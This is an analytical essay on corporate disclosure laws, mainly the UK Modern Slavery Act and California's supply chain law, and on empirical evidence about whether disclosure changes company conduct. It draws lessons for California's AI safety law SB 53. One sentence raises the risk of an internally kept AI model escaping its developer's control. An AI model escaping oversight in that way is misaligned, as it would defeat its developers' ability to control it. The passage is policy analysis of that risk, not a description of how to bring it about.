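A company can publish only what it knows, so Pinnington and colleagues separated discovering what happens in a supply chain from deciding to disclose it. They concluded that discovery was the bigger problem. Of the 95 companies, 93 did not report any past effort to map their supply chains or any plan to do so. The energy company Drax came closest to a plan, but it promised only to "benchmark available tools" for mapping its more difficult supply chains.

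Their reasoning resembles the unravelling argument. A company that had mapped its suppliers would want credit for the work, so a company that does not mention mapping probably has not done it. The inference is reasonable for mapping, training and performance measures because these make a company look responsible. It is much weaker for cases of forced labour, which a company has reason to hide.

Even for mapping, a company may have done the work without disclosing it. Nike collected information on its suppliers but declined to publish it for several years before changing its policy. A company may fear that competitors will approach its best suppliers, or that campaigners will investigate the factories it names. Most of the 93 companies had probably done little mapping, but any one of them could have had an unpublished map.

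If discovery is the weak point, requiring longer statements will achieve little on its own. The government could instead require companies to map their supply chains, or give bidders for public contracts extra marks for doing so. Pinnington and colleagues also wanted companies to get credit for admitting what they did not know and setting dates for finding out. None of the 95 companies was fully open about the gaps in its knowledge. Some acknowledged that forced labour could occur anywhere in their operations or supply chains, without identifying a gap in their knowledge or committing to close it.

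A dangerous capability that nobody has tested for is an AI developer's equivalent of an unmapped supply chain. Readers would learn more about what the developer doesn't know from a framework that listed the missing tests, with a date for each, than from a general warning that testing has limits.

A dated promise also lets outsiders check the next year's statement for results. The builders' merchant Travis Perkins wrote that it would set appropriate performance indicators for its modern slavery work during 2019. Its next statement, published in April 2020, contained only one indicator, which concerned training. This kind of check works only when a promise is specific, which gives cautious companies a reason to make vague ones. It also cannot show whether a company that reports keeping its promise has done so.

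### How many companies complied

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) found that 40 per cent of companies were still not complying with the law after five years of statements. No company had received an injunction or an administrative penalty for failing to report.

The human rights group Walk Free, working with the company-data platform WikiRate, found that only 20 per cent of UK statements met the minimum reporting requirements, compared with 36 per cent in Australia (*Modern slavery laws in the UK and Australia are failing*, 2025).

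Estimates like these depend heavily on which companies researchers include and what they count as compliance. Flynn and Walker (2021) found that 43 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, had published no statement, or about 12 per cent. A company that publishes a statement still breaks the law if no director signed it or if its homepage doesn't link to it. A missing signature suggests that the company gave the duty little attention or expected nobody to check, though it is almost no evidence about conditions in a factory.

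The Resource Centre went further and concluded that the Act had not significantly improved companies' practices. That is plausible given the statements, but they cannot prove it, because some companies may have changed their purchasing and described it badly, while others may have described changes they would have made without the Act. Testing the conclusion requires evidence from outside the statements, which researchers have looked for mainly when studying the California law.

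Walk Free attributes Australia's higher rate of compliance largely to stricter legal requirements and clearer government guidance. Neither Australia nor the UK could fine a company for a poor statement, so fines do not explain the gap. Company size might explain some of it, because Australia's revenue threshold of A$100 million (roughly £50 million) is higher than the UK's £36 million and excludes some smaller companies that would have fewer staff to prepare a statement.

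Walk Free's other figures are better evidence of conduct than compliance rates are. In its assessment of more than 2,000 statements from the two countries, 34 per cent of companies reported engaging with workers or trade unions, and 15 per cent addressed low pay and underpayment, which Walk Free calls a key driver of exploitation. Both cost more than writing a policy. Workers often know about abuses that visiting inspectors miss, and higher wages may require the buyer to pay more. In Australia, 40 per cent of companies used performance indicators to assess modern slavery risks, but only 6 per cent used indicators meant to measure real-world impact.

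### What a low count of cases means

Only 14 per cent of the companies in Walk Free's assessment reported finding modern slavery in their supply chains. Walk Free contrasts this with the 50 million people it says live in modern slavery worldwide, and suggests that companies are failing to detect or disclose cases. That is plausible, but the 14 per cent figure could have very different causes.

The share of companies that report a case of forced labour equals the share that have one in their supply chains, multiplied by the chance that such a company finds it and the chance that a company that finds it reports it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 per cent of companies have a case, 40 per cent of those find it, and half of those that find it report it. Then 14 per cent of all companies report a case (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5). The share is also 14 per cent if only 20 per cent have a case, 70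 per cent of those find it, and all of those that find it report it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reported share how common forced labour is or how hard companies look for it.

A company that reports more cases of modern slavery may be behaving better than one that reports fewer. HP disclosed that eight suppliers showed indicators of modern slavery, including charging workers recruitment fees, and that one of them had also withheld passports and other personal documents. The defence company Babcock reported that it had identified no cases during the year and considered its exposure low. Ranking the two by number of cases would put Babcock first, although HP gave much better evidence that it had looked for them.

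A count of problems is more useful when the company also reports how much it inspected. HP and Microsoft gave figures for both their audits and the problems those audits found. If a company doubled its inspections and found twice as many problems, the rise would probably reflect the extra inspections. If it found more problems with the same number of inspections, conditions might have worsened or its inspectors might have improved. Even when a company reports both figures, its social audits can miss forced labour.

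California's yearly summary of AI safety incidents, due from 2027, will be just as hard to interpret. A low number could mean that models rarely cause incidents, that developers fail to notice them, or that developers decide that what they noticed falls outside the law's narrow definition.

### Disclosure-only and due-diligence laws compared

Due-diligence laws try to solve the discovery problem by requiring companies to look for abuses. Wielga (2025) observes in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws’ Disclosure Requirements* that most laws regulate behaviour. Due-diligence laws do too, but they also require disclosure, so researchers can compare what companies write under each kind of law.

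Between November 2024 and February 2025, Walk Free and WikiRate collected company disclosures made under due-diligence laws in France, Germany and Norway, and compared the three systems with the disclosure-only laws in the UK and Australia. Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance* (2025) calls due-diligence laws the "gold standard" for corporate accountability when governments design and enforce them well. It also found that disclosure quality varied among the three countries. *Behind the data* (Froehlich 2025), WikiRate's account of the project, acknowledges that company disclosures under these laws still lack transparency.

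The laws differ in whom they cover as well as in what they require:

| Country | Duty to look for harm and act on it | Companies covered at the time of the study | Duty to disclose incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | Turnover of at least £36 million | No |
| Australia | No | Revenue of at least A$100 million | No |
| France | Yes | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | No |
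| Germany | Yes | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | Roughly 50 employees or more, with alternative tests based on sales and assets | No |

The clearest numerical result comes from Germany, whose law required companies to disclose incidents of exploitation. Walk Free's *5 lessons governments can learn to build stronger laws* (2025) reports twice as many incident reports there as in France or Norway. This suggests that companies disclose more when a law specifies what they must disclose. The comparison between Australia and the UK suggests the same, since neither country requires due diligence but Australia prescribes more of what companies must report. The German result cannot show that due-diligence laws work better than disclosure-only laws, because Germany, France and Norway all require due diligence.

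Company size probably does not explain Germany's lead over France. Larger companies have more suppliers and more staff to investigate them, so they should be more likely to find incidents. But the French law applies only to very large companies, and those companies reported fewer. Size could help explain Germany's lead over Norway, whose law reaches much smaller companies. Industry could matter in both comparisons, because a carmaker that buys parts and minerals from many countries has more places to find forced labour than a domestic service company.

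The comparison with the UK is less secure. A French company with 5,000 employees probably has lawyers, sustainability staff and investors who ask about human rights, so it might write a better statement than a British company with £36 million in turnover even if both were under the same law. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing what the same multinational publishes under the British and French laws. They could also use the German law, which covered companies with at least 3,000 employees from 2023 and those with at least 1,000 from 2024. If the law caused better reporting, the smaller companies' reports should have improved later than the larger companies' reports.

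Even with due diligence, companies' statements still had the familiar weaknesses. Walk Free found that many companies disclosed incidents but gave little information about what had happened, where, or how they had helped the workers. Only a few identified an incident specifically as forced labour or modern slavery. Most reported having a complaints channel, but few explained how workers would learn about it or whether they could use it safely.

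Some evidence about these laws comes from outside the companies' statements. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Progress and pushback* describes a 2025 ruling against the French postal company La Poste as the first conviction under France's due-diligence law. Schufft's *Germany* (2026) presents examples, gathered by the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor, of workers and human rights defenders using the German law to assert their rights. Supporters of the law selected these examples, so they show that it can help workers but not how often it does. They also show that people outside a company can use the law to challenge its conduct and not only its paperwork, which a disclosure-only law does not allow. SB 53 gives the public no equivalent power to seek penalties.

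### The argument for going beyond disclosure

Hess has described disclosure laws as a "transparency trap". They attract governments because they cost little to run, but companies use the statements to manage their image, so the laws do not achieve their purpose. The trap can last because governments can point to the law, and companies to their statements, whenever someone demands stronger action. Solicitors Journal's *Modern slavery reform* argues that the British approach has reached its limits because section 54 does not require companies to take any particular action.

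The history of section 54 gives some support to this view. According to *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a brief from the British legal research institute BIICL, reviews in 2019 and 2024 recommended changing both the law and its guidance. The government accepted most of the recommendations but, until 2026, acted only on those that needed no legislation.

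Defenders of disclosure can reply that it prepared companies and governments for stricter laws. The law firm Travers Smith, in its *Modern Slavery Act* briefing, credits the Act with drawing managers' attention to risks that had not been a high priority. A company that has to publish a statement must assign someone to write it, and that person may then advocate for better practice. Campaigners could also use the thousands of published statements to show that the law was failing.

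Companies that have spent money tackling forced labour may also come to favour stricter rules. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), the government's impact assessment for its reforms, reports that businesses want a stronger regime so that those that spend resources on tackling forced labour are not at a disadvantage. But it links this demand to other countries' due-diligence laws and import bans, which may have influenced British businesses more than their own statements did. The order of events is consistent with disclosure leading to stricter law, but does not show that it did. Even if it did, that would support disclosure as a temporary stage, not leaving an ineffective law unchanged for a decade.

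### The UK reforms of 2026

The government introduced its reforms on 30 June 2026 in a much larger bill on immigration and asylum. According to the Home Office, section 54 covers about 22,000 commercial organisations. The Bill would require them to report on six topics and publish their statements on a central registry. Publishing on the registry is currently voluntary, according to the Home Office's *Transparency in supply chains* guidance. The Bill would also extend the duty to public bodies with budgets of £36 million or more, set a deadline for publication and introduce civil penalties.

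The deadline would be six months after the financial year ends. Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Reporting* adds that whoever signs a statement would have to declare it accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. A director who had asked staff few questions could still make that declaration honestly.

Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments To The UK Modern Slavery Act* describes a proposed maximum penalty of £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The government could impose only one penalty per statement per financial year, and only if the organisation had no reasonable excuse. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a penalty of up to £100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the developer's size.

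The Bill would make section 54 stricter and raise the penalty, but the law would still require only disclosure, not due diligence. Travers Smith describes the Bill's approach as "comply or explain", meaning that a company with no policy or training on modern slavery would have to say so and give its reasons. A company could therefore still take no action against forced labour without breaking the law. The Australian and German results suggest that prescribed topics would produce fuller statements, but the Bill would not require companies to do the mapping that most government suppliers had not reported.

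BIICL expects more organisations to publish statements but doubts that the quality will improve significantly. In the *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026), the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner welcomes the stronger reporting duty but argues that it "needs to go further".

The Home Office plans to judge the reform mainly by what organisations publish. Its indicators of success are more statements on the registry, penalties that lead companies to publish, better reports covering all six topics, and the start of reporting by public bodies. None measures how many workers are freed from forced labour or whether companies change how they buy goods. The assessment suggests that the Bill may encourage businesses to identify more potential victims, but does not estimate the monetary value of the supply chain measure's benefits.

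The cost estimate also suggests that the government does not expect the law to force much new investigation. The Home Office puts the net cost to business of the entire Bill at £2.1 million over ten years. Even if all of that fell on the 22,000 organisations that section 54 covers, it would come to about £95 each, which would not pay for mapping a supply chain. The supply chain costs the Home Office describes are for reading the new rules and uploading statements, though some companies may choose to spend far more.

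The House of Commons passed the Bill by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill*. On 27 November, UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) listed it as still before the House of Lords. If it becomes law, ministers will have to make separate regulations before they can fine a company.

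## Whether disclosure laws changed operations

Economists have studied the effects of disclosure laws using records that the companies do not write themselves, such as mine inspectors' citations, accredited verifiers' checks of factory emissions, and government measurements of air pollution. They compared companies covered by a disclosure law with similar companies that were not. In the main studies, the covered companies improved by 8 to 15 per cent. The most reliable results come from industries where someone was already checking the companies' conduct, which is not the case for frontier AI in California.

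### How the comparisons work

A simple before-and-after comparison credits a law with everything else that changed at the same time. Difference-in-differences, the method behind most of these studies, subtracts the change that happened to companies outside the law. Suppose a law makes large retailers disclose how they deal with forced labour, and inspectors record labour violations at their suppliers. The figures here are invented:

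| | Violations per 100 inspections, before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of covered companies | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Suppliers of other companies | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −4 |

Violations fell by six at the covered companies' suppliers, but they also fell by two where no law applied. If violations at the covered companies' suppliers would also have fallen by two without the law, the law accounts for the other four. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can check whether violations in the two groups followed similar trends before the law, but they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

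The estimate is wrong if something else affected only the covered companies at about the same time, such as a scandal involving large retailers. It is too small if companies the law did not cover copied those it did. The method also cannot correct for a bad measure. If the retailers had counted the violations themselves, the fall of four might mean only that they had become more careful about what they wrote down.

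### California's supply chain law

The closest test of an unchecked narrative disclosure is *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022), a study of California's supply chain law by Guoman She of the University of Hong Kong. A Boston College research brief, *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, appears to describe the same study and gives the sample as 1,500 companies from 2005 to 2016, with nearly 10,000 yearly observations.

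Companies covered by the law increased their due diligence on suppliers, according to HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary of the study. Their suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15 per cent, and the suppliers broke labour laws less often. The law changed operations as well as reporting, since some companies stopped buying from suppliers with bad records and some began buying from suppliers with good ones.

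The supplier results deserve more weight than the increase in due diligence. The law makes companies describe their due diligence, so any measure that relied on those descriptions would rise even if companies did nothing new, but a buyer cannot improve its suppliers' records by rewriting its own statement. The fall in labour violations is the most persuasive part of the study, because a supplier's rating could rise just because the supplier published better policies. However, violations are counted only if somebody finds them, and a 15 per cent improvement in measured performance does not mean that 15 per cent fewer people were in forced labour.

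The effects were stronger for companies that non-governmental organisations monitored and for those with more socially minded institutional investors. They were also stronger where customers cared more about social issues, where suppliers were in countries with a higher risk of labour abuse, and where the law did more to make companies' disclosures comparable. This pattern supports She's explanation that companies acted because they expected outsiders to read and compare their disclosures. If supply chains had been improving everywhere, the improvement would be less likely to be concentrated in companies that campaigners watched.

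However, campaigners do not choose their targets at random. In April 2013, fifteen months after the law took effect, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers in factories that made clothes for Western retailers. The disaster put pressure on many of the companies that the California law covered, and probably most on those that campaigners were already watching, so it could produce the same pattern as the law. An improvement that began before April 2013, or an equally large improvement among manufacturers outside the clothing industry, would help to rule out this explanation.

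HKU Business School's summary also stresses that companies improved without government pressure or the threat of a legal penalty. This probably overstates how free they were from legal risk. Perkins Coie (2024) describes action by the Attorney General as the Act's exclusive remedy, but adds that class actions under other California statutes are likely. In 2015 the Attorney General wrote to more than 1,700 companies to say that the state was enforcing the Act (*California Enforces Transparency in Supply Chains Act*, 2015). That August, a shopper sued Costco, alleging that it knew of slave labour in its Thai prawn supply chain and had not told customers. The letters and the lawsuit came too late to explain any improvement in the law's first three years, but companies may already have expected enforcement or lawsuits.

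The average improvement that She found among suppliers could have come from a minority of companies, which would be consistent with the poor quality of most modern slavery statements. If suppliers improved by 60 per cent at a quarter of the companies and not at all at the rest, the average improvement would be 15 per cent. The stronger effects at closely watched companies suggest that something like this happened.

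### Buying suppliers or moving elsewhere

A second study of the same law found that companies responded by buying businesses in their own supply chains. Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, compared covered companies with others from 2008 to 2014. After the law passed, the chance that a covered company made such an acquisition in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points relative to the others, a large increase compared with the whole-sample average of 3 per cent. Most of the acquired businesses supplied the buyer's industry, and covered companies also cut their number of suppliers.

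A local takeover boom does not seem to explain Yu's result, although most of the covered companies in the sample had their headquarters in California. A general boom should also have increased acquisitions unrelated to the supply chain, but Yu found no similar rise in those, and the result held among companies based outside California. The effect was concentrated among companies facing campaigners, socially responsible investors and consumers, as in She's study, and among those at greater risk of lawsuits.

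Acquisitions are expensive, so they are good evidence that the law affected decisions. They are weaker evidence that it helped workers, because although a company that buys a factory gains control over conditions there, the workers at a supplier it drops may keep producing for another buyer. She's results have the same limitation where companies switched suppliers, since the buyer's supply chain improves even if conditions stay the same in every factory.

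Companies can also respond to disclosure laws by moving problems to places where they are harder to see. *Migration of Global Supply Chains* examined broader laws on environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosure, which different countries introduced at different times. After these laws, companies chose more new suppliers in countries with weak enforcement and little public information about ESG issues. This points in the opposite direction from She's result. One possible reason is that the California law specifically requires disclosure about suppliers, while a general ESG report may include little about them.

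An AI developer could similarly avoid publishing an assessment of a worrying model by keeping the model for its own research, because SB 53 keeps summaries of the risks from internal use confidential. Withholding the model from the public might reduce the danger from malicious users but leave unchanged, or even increase, the danger of the model escaping its developer's control.

### Why share prices say little about conduct

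Investors have money at stake when a disclosure law passes, so their reaction may give some indication of what companies will do. In *Shareholder wealth effects of modern slavery regulation*, Cousins, Dutordoir and colleagues (2019) used an event study to test whether the share prices of 357 British companies moved more than normal on the dates of eight events in the adoption of the UK's Modern Slavery Act. They found no significant average reaction to the events, individually or combined.

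Share prices reflect expected profits, so this result has several possible explanations. Investors may have expected companies to publish a statement and carry on as before, or they may have foreseen the law and adjusted prices earlier. They may also have expected large changes whose costs and benefits cancelled out. For example, if a retailer changes its conduct by spending £10 million on factory inspections and gains £10 million from loyal customers, its share price should not move.

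The average also hid differences between companies. In a smaller group of 205, share prices did better at companies with a record of low slavery risk, which suggests that investors expected the Act to give those companies an advantage. But prices also did better in industries where slavery was more common, perhaps because investors expected those industries to gain from reducing it. Both explanations are guesses about investors' expectations, and neither describes what companies did.

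The California law gives more direct evidence that share prices can be badly misleading. In *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey and colleagues found that the shares of 105 retailers fell significantly when the law passed, with larger falls at bigger companies and those with riskier supply chains, yet they judged the retailers' responses symbolic. Investors may have expected costs from lawsuits, paperwork or bad publicity rather than from reform. *Market Reaction to Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* found an average fall of 0.79 per cent when the European Union adopted wider reporting rules, which could have the same explanations.

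### Mine safety records in financial reports

The best-documented effect comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act that required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. They also had to announce any imminent-danger order they received within four business days. A government agency had been publishing all of this information on its website since 2000, so the new law only put it where investors and journalists were more likely to see it.

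*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines from 2002 to 2013, with a main sample of 2,726 mines belonging to SEC-registered companies and 23,533 belonging to other companies. At the SEC-registered companies' mines, citations for breaking safety rules, measured per inspection hour, fell by 11 per cent and injuries fell by 13 per cent, relative to the other mines. The study appeared in a journal as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017).

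Covered mines averaged 1.45 injuries for every 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. At that rate, a mine with 1,000 workers would have about two fewer injuries a year under the law. The study counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week.

As safety improved, coal mines covered by the disclosure law produced 7.1 per cent less coal per hour worked relative to other coal mines, which Christensen and colleagues estimate cost about 0.9 per cent of revenue. This drop in productivity makes the safety improvement more believable, because a company that had only changed its records would have no reason to dig more slowly. Covered companies also became somewhat more likely to close their most dangerous mines.

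Companies had to report only serious citations to investors, but minor citations fell too, which suggests that the drop did not come from inspectors going easier on these companies. An inspector who was protecting a company would have downgraded serious citations to minor ones, and minor citations would have risen. Mines report their own injuries, so the injury figures are not fully independent, but the injuries in the study are hard to hide and failing to report one can lead to prison.

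The main threat to the result is that public anger after the Upper Big Branch disaster may have pushed large, well-known companies to improve more than small private ones, with or without the disclosure rule. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at an earlier law, which Congress passed in 2006 after similar disasters and which applied to every mine. Mines that the disclosure rule would later cover responded to the 2006 law in much the same way as other mines. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, although the 2010 disaster killed more people and may have hurt listed companies more.

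Share prices are more informative here than in the studies of the slavery laws, because investors were reacting to news about a particular mine. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent over two days. Among companies that announced more than one, shares fell by an average of about 2 per cent after the first announcement. Before the law, the agency had posted such orders on its website, and share prices had not noticeably moved. The price falls are only weakly statistically significant, but mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with an announcement. Managers therefore had a financial reason to avoid another order. They may also have paid more attention because senior executives now had to certify the safety record every quarter.

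### Carbon emissions in British annual reports

Britain created a similar experiment in 2013 by requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Again, much of the information was already public. Large industrial sites across Europe had to report their emissions to a register under the EU's emissions trading system, but to find a company's total, a reader had to work out which sites it owned and add up their figures.

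Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 British companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies' direct emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Emissions also fell relative to sales and production costs, so the companies had not simply shrunk. Their profit margins did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, or with sites in several industries and countries, reduced their emissions by less.

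The outcome measure is better than in most research on disclosure. Companies in the trading system must hold allowances for their emissions, which gives them a reason to understate them, and the system uses accredited verifiers to prevent this. The same rules applied to British and other European companies before and after 2013. The fall therefore could not have come from a change in how companies wrote their annual reports.

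This comparison is less reliable than the one for mines. All 24 companies were British, so the estimate could include the effect of any other change that affected British industry after 2013. The most obvious was an extra British charge on emissions from power stations, so Downar and colleagues excluded power stations. The disclosure regulations also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which Downar and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed. With so few companies, decisions at three or four of them could move the average.

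Companies may have achieved some of the reduction by moving emissions elsewhere. A manufacturer can close its own generator and buy electricity, or have a foreign supplier make the parts whose production pollutes most. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* found that direct emissions rose at foreign suppliers of the affected British companies, especially suppliers that had long and close relationships with them. The 8 per cent fall at the companies' own sites therefore probably overstates the benefit to the climate.

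### Social responsibility reports in China

The mine and carbon rules require companies to report numbers. China's rule is closer to the slavery laws because, from 2008, it required some listed companies to publish a general report on social responsibility but didn't require them to spend money on it. According to Downar and colleagues' summary of a 2018 study by Chen, Hung and Wang, wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where the affected companies were located, and the companies became less profitable.

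The study measures pollution across whole cities, which is harder for one company to misreport than its own emissions. But cities also contain many other polluters and have local governments with their own targets, which weakens the study. The national government was pressing local officials to reduce sulphur dioxide in the same years, and if it pressed hardest in cities with large listed companies, pollution there would have fallen even without any reports. The companies' loss of profit is useful supporting evidence because it suggests that they were spending money on something.

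During a national campaign against poverty, some Chinese companies had to disclose their contributions in their ESG reports. In *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024) found that these companies gave more to poverty relief than companies without the requirement, but also polluted more. Pollution rose most at companies that were short of money or faced strong competition, which suggests that they paid for the donations by cutting back on environmental protection.

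Safety laws for AI could have the same side effect. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so a developer with a fixed number of safety staff might move some of them away from fraud, privacy or users' mental health. That might be the right choice if catastrophic risk had been neglected, but a study of the ten subjects in the Act would not measure the reduced work in those other areas.

### When reports improve more than conduct

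Companies can also report an improvement that did not happen. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell a great deal, and supporters of disclosure often cite the programme as a success. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that when factories reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

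They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented or rounded numbers tend not to follow it. The factories' reports for lead and nitric acid departed from the pattern, which suggested they were inaccurate.

Neither test proves that factories lied, because air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses outside the programme, and many factories estimate their releases with formulas instead of measuring them. But with only the factories' own figures, researchers would have credited the law with more than it achieved. The evidence from British carbon reporting is more reassuring. Verified figures showed that emissions fell after 2013, and according to Downar and colleagues, a study by Grewal found the same using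 companies' own figures.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They looked at American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for and disclose their own violations. These sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

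These sites resemble developers under SB 53 more closely than a retailer does, because they had made a specific commitment about their own conduct. The comparison is unfavourable to the Act, because developers face no routine inspection and now make their promises under a legal duty. However, the major developers wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, and Short and Toffel's result suggests that they will comply better with those promises than with any they added only because the law required it.

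### Which features of a law matter

The mandates differ in what companies disclose, whether anyone checks it and how researchers measured the result:

| Mandate | Number or narrative | Routine check | Outcome that researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mine safety records | Mostly numbers | Yes, government inspectors | Inspectors' citations; injuries that mines report under threat of prosecution | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
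| UK carbon reporting | Number | Yes, auditors review the report and verifiers check site emissions | Verified emissions | Down 8%, with some movement to suppliers |
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Number | Little | Government air monitors | Reported reductions not always matched in the air |
| China's social responsibility reports | Mostly narrative | No compulsory audit | Pollution in the companies' cities | Pollution down |
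| California supply chain law | Narrative on five topics | No | Suppliers' human rights performance and labour violations | Performance up 15%, violations down |
| UK Modern Slavery Act, section 54 | Narrative | No | Share prices only | No average reaction |
| SB 53 | Mostly narrative, on ten subjects | No | None so far | Unknown |

The California supply chain law has the largest percentage effect in the table, although it requires neither numbers nor checking and the mine and carbon rules require both. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a 15 per cent rise in a supplier's performance might matter less than a 13 per cent fall in injuries. Still, the table does not support the idea that a law requiring only narrative disclosure is bound to fail.

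Whether anyone checks the figures matters more to how far the results can be trusted. The mine and carbon studies used figures that inspectors or verifiers had examined, and their findings held up against several alternative explanations. The toxic emissions programme also required numbers, but with little checking, reported emissions fell more than air pollution did. An unverified number may even be more misleading than a vague paragraph, because it looks like a measurement.

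It is unclear from the evidence which feature of the mandates changed operations. The two checked mandates also had a regulator that could punish the conduct itself, by fining an unsafe mine or charging for emissions. Disclosure added publicity to existing enforcement, and might have achieved much less alone. Disclosure also probably looks more effective in these studies than it is, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

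Of the disclosures in the table, those under the California supply chain law most resemble a safety framework. Both are narratives on a fixed list of topics, and nobody routinely checks either one. She's study of that law is therefore the best evidence that a law like SB 53 could change conduct, and SB 53 has the further advantage of requiring developers to do what their frameworks say. But the study found the largest effects where campaigners were watching, and campaigners can interview factory workers without the retailer's permission. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is public, including whether its safeguards are easy to get around, but they cannot see whether the developer ran the promised tests before release or what it does with models it doesn't release.

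Lawmakers could bring SB 53 closer to the mine safety rule by requiring a figure that someone other than the developer records. It could be the share of an outside evaluator's attempts that got past a model's safeguards, measured the same way for every developer and published with each release.

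## How outside pressure shapes what is reported

California's supply chain law had its largest measured effects on companies that campaigners and socially minded investors were watching. These groups can't inspect or fine a company, but they can publicise a poor statement, vote against directors or move their money elsewhere. These threats work better on some companies than on others. Because outsiders usually start from the published document, a company can often satisfy them by improving only the document.

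### What large British companies responded to

For *Corporate Responses to Modern Slavery Risks* (2020), Flynn and Walker read 299 of the first statements that FTSE 350 companies published under the UK's Modern Slavery Act. They recorded which outside influences each company mentioned and what changes it reported.

The study sorted the influences on company reporting into three types proposed by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. Coercive pressure comes from people who can punish or shame a company, such as campaigners who press it to adopt international human rights agreements. Mimetic pressure leads companies to copy each other, for example in industry initiatives where members share methods. Normative pressure comes from professional standards, such as those of the institute that accredits purchasing managers. Companies mentioned human rights agreements most often and professional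 bodies least.

The hundred largest companies, which make up the FTSE 100, reported more outside influence and more action than the next 250:

| Reported in the statement | FTSE 100 | FTSE 250 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one international human rights agreement | 65.7% | 33.5% |
| An industry or multi-stakeholder initiative | Over 35% | 6.5% |
| Supplier contracts that rule out forced labour | 72.7% | 51.5% |
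| A working, steering or advisory group on modern slavery | 27.3% | 9% |
| At least one performance indicator on modern slavery | 45.5% | 25% |
| Training for the company's own staff | Over 91% | Almost 80% |
| Training for suppliers | 27.3% | 7% |

Publication also varied by industry. Of the 43 companies that published no statement, 30 were in finance and insurance, and only one was in the FTSE 100. Few people associate insurers with slavery, although insurers buy catering and building services, where the risk is high. Flynn and Walker concluded that pressure from campaigners and consumers may work on supermarkets and other well-known companies but is less suited to companies the public rarely notices. Their example of successful pressure is the Seafood Task Force, which emerged after consumers became concerned about slavery in the Thai prawn industry.

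The study is weaker evidence that outside pressure caused the changes. Companies in industry initiatives were more likely to have performance indicators on modern slavery, but the correlation was 0.33, so membership accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation. Flynn and Walker took both membership and indicators from the same company statement, so the statement's length may explain part of the correlation. FTSE 100 statements averaged 3.5 pages and FTSE 250 statements 2.3, and a longer statement has more room to mention both a United Nations agreement and a working group. They also did not assess whether the reported changes had any effect on forced labour.

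The findings on imitation are more convincing, because the evidence is the text of the statements. Companies put similar language into supplier contracts and chose the same performance indicators, and more than a third wrote that they had "zero tolerance" of slavery. The Act did not specify what a good statement contains, so copying a respected competitor was a safe choice. A company that admitted something its competitors left out would have invited questions. Imitation can spread useful practices, such as contract terms against forced labour, but it spreads empty phrases just as easily, because a company can copy a competitor's paragraph about factory inspections without knowing how the competitor carries them out.

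### When the government wrote to companies

In March 2021 the British government opened a voluntary online registry for modern slavery statements and asked 15,824 organisations to submit theirs. Carle and Brewer (2023), in *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, analysed 30,849 registry entries for 2020 to 2022 to see whether this outreach improved the statements. They used the answers on the registry's form, where a company selects "yes" or "no" for each of the six topics that the government recommends covering, and did not score the statements themselves.

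The average entry covered 5.50 topics for 2020, 5.53 for 2021 and 5.66 for 2022. The improvement was tiny, about one more topic for every six entries, and the year of the statement explained about 0.5 per cent of the variation between entries. Carle and Brewer still concluded that statements became more robust after the outreach.

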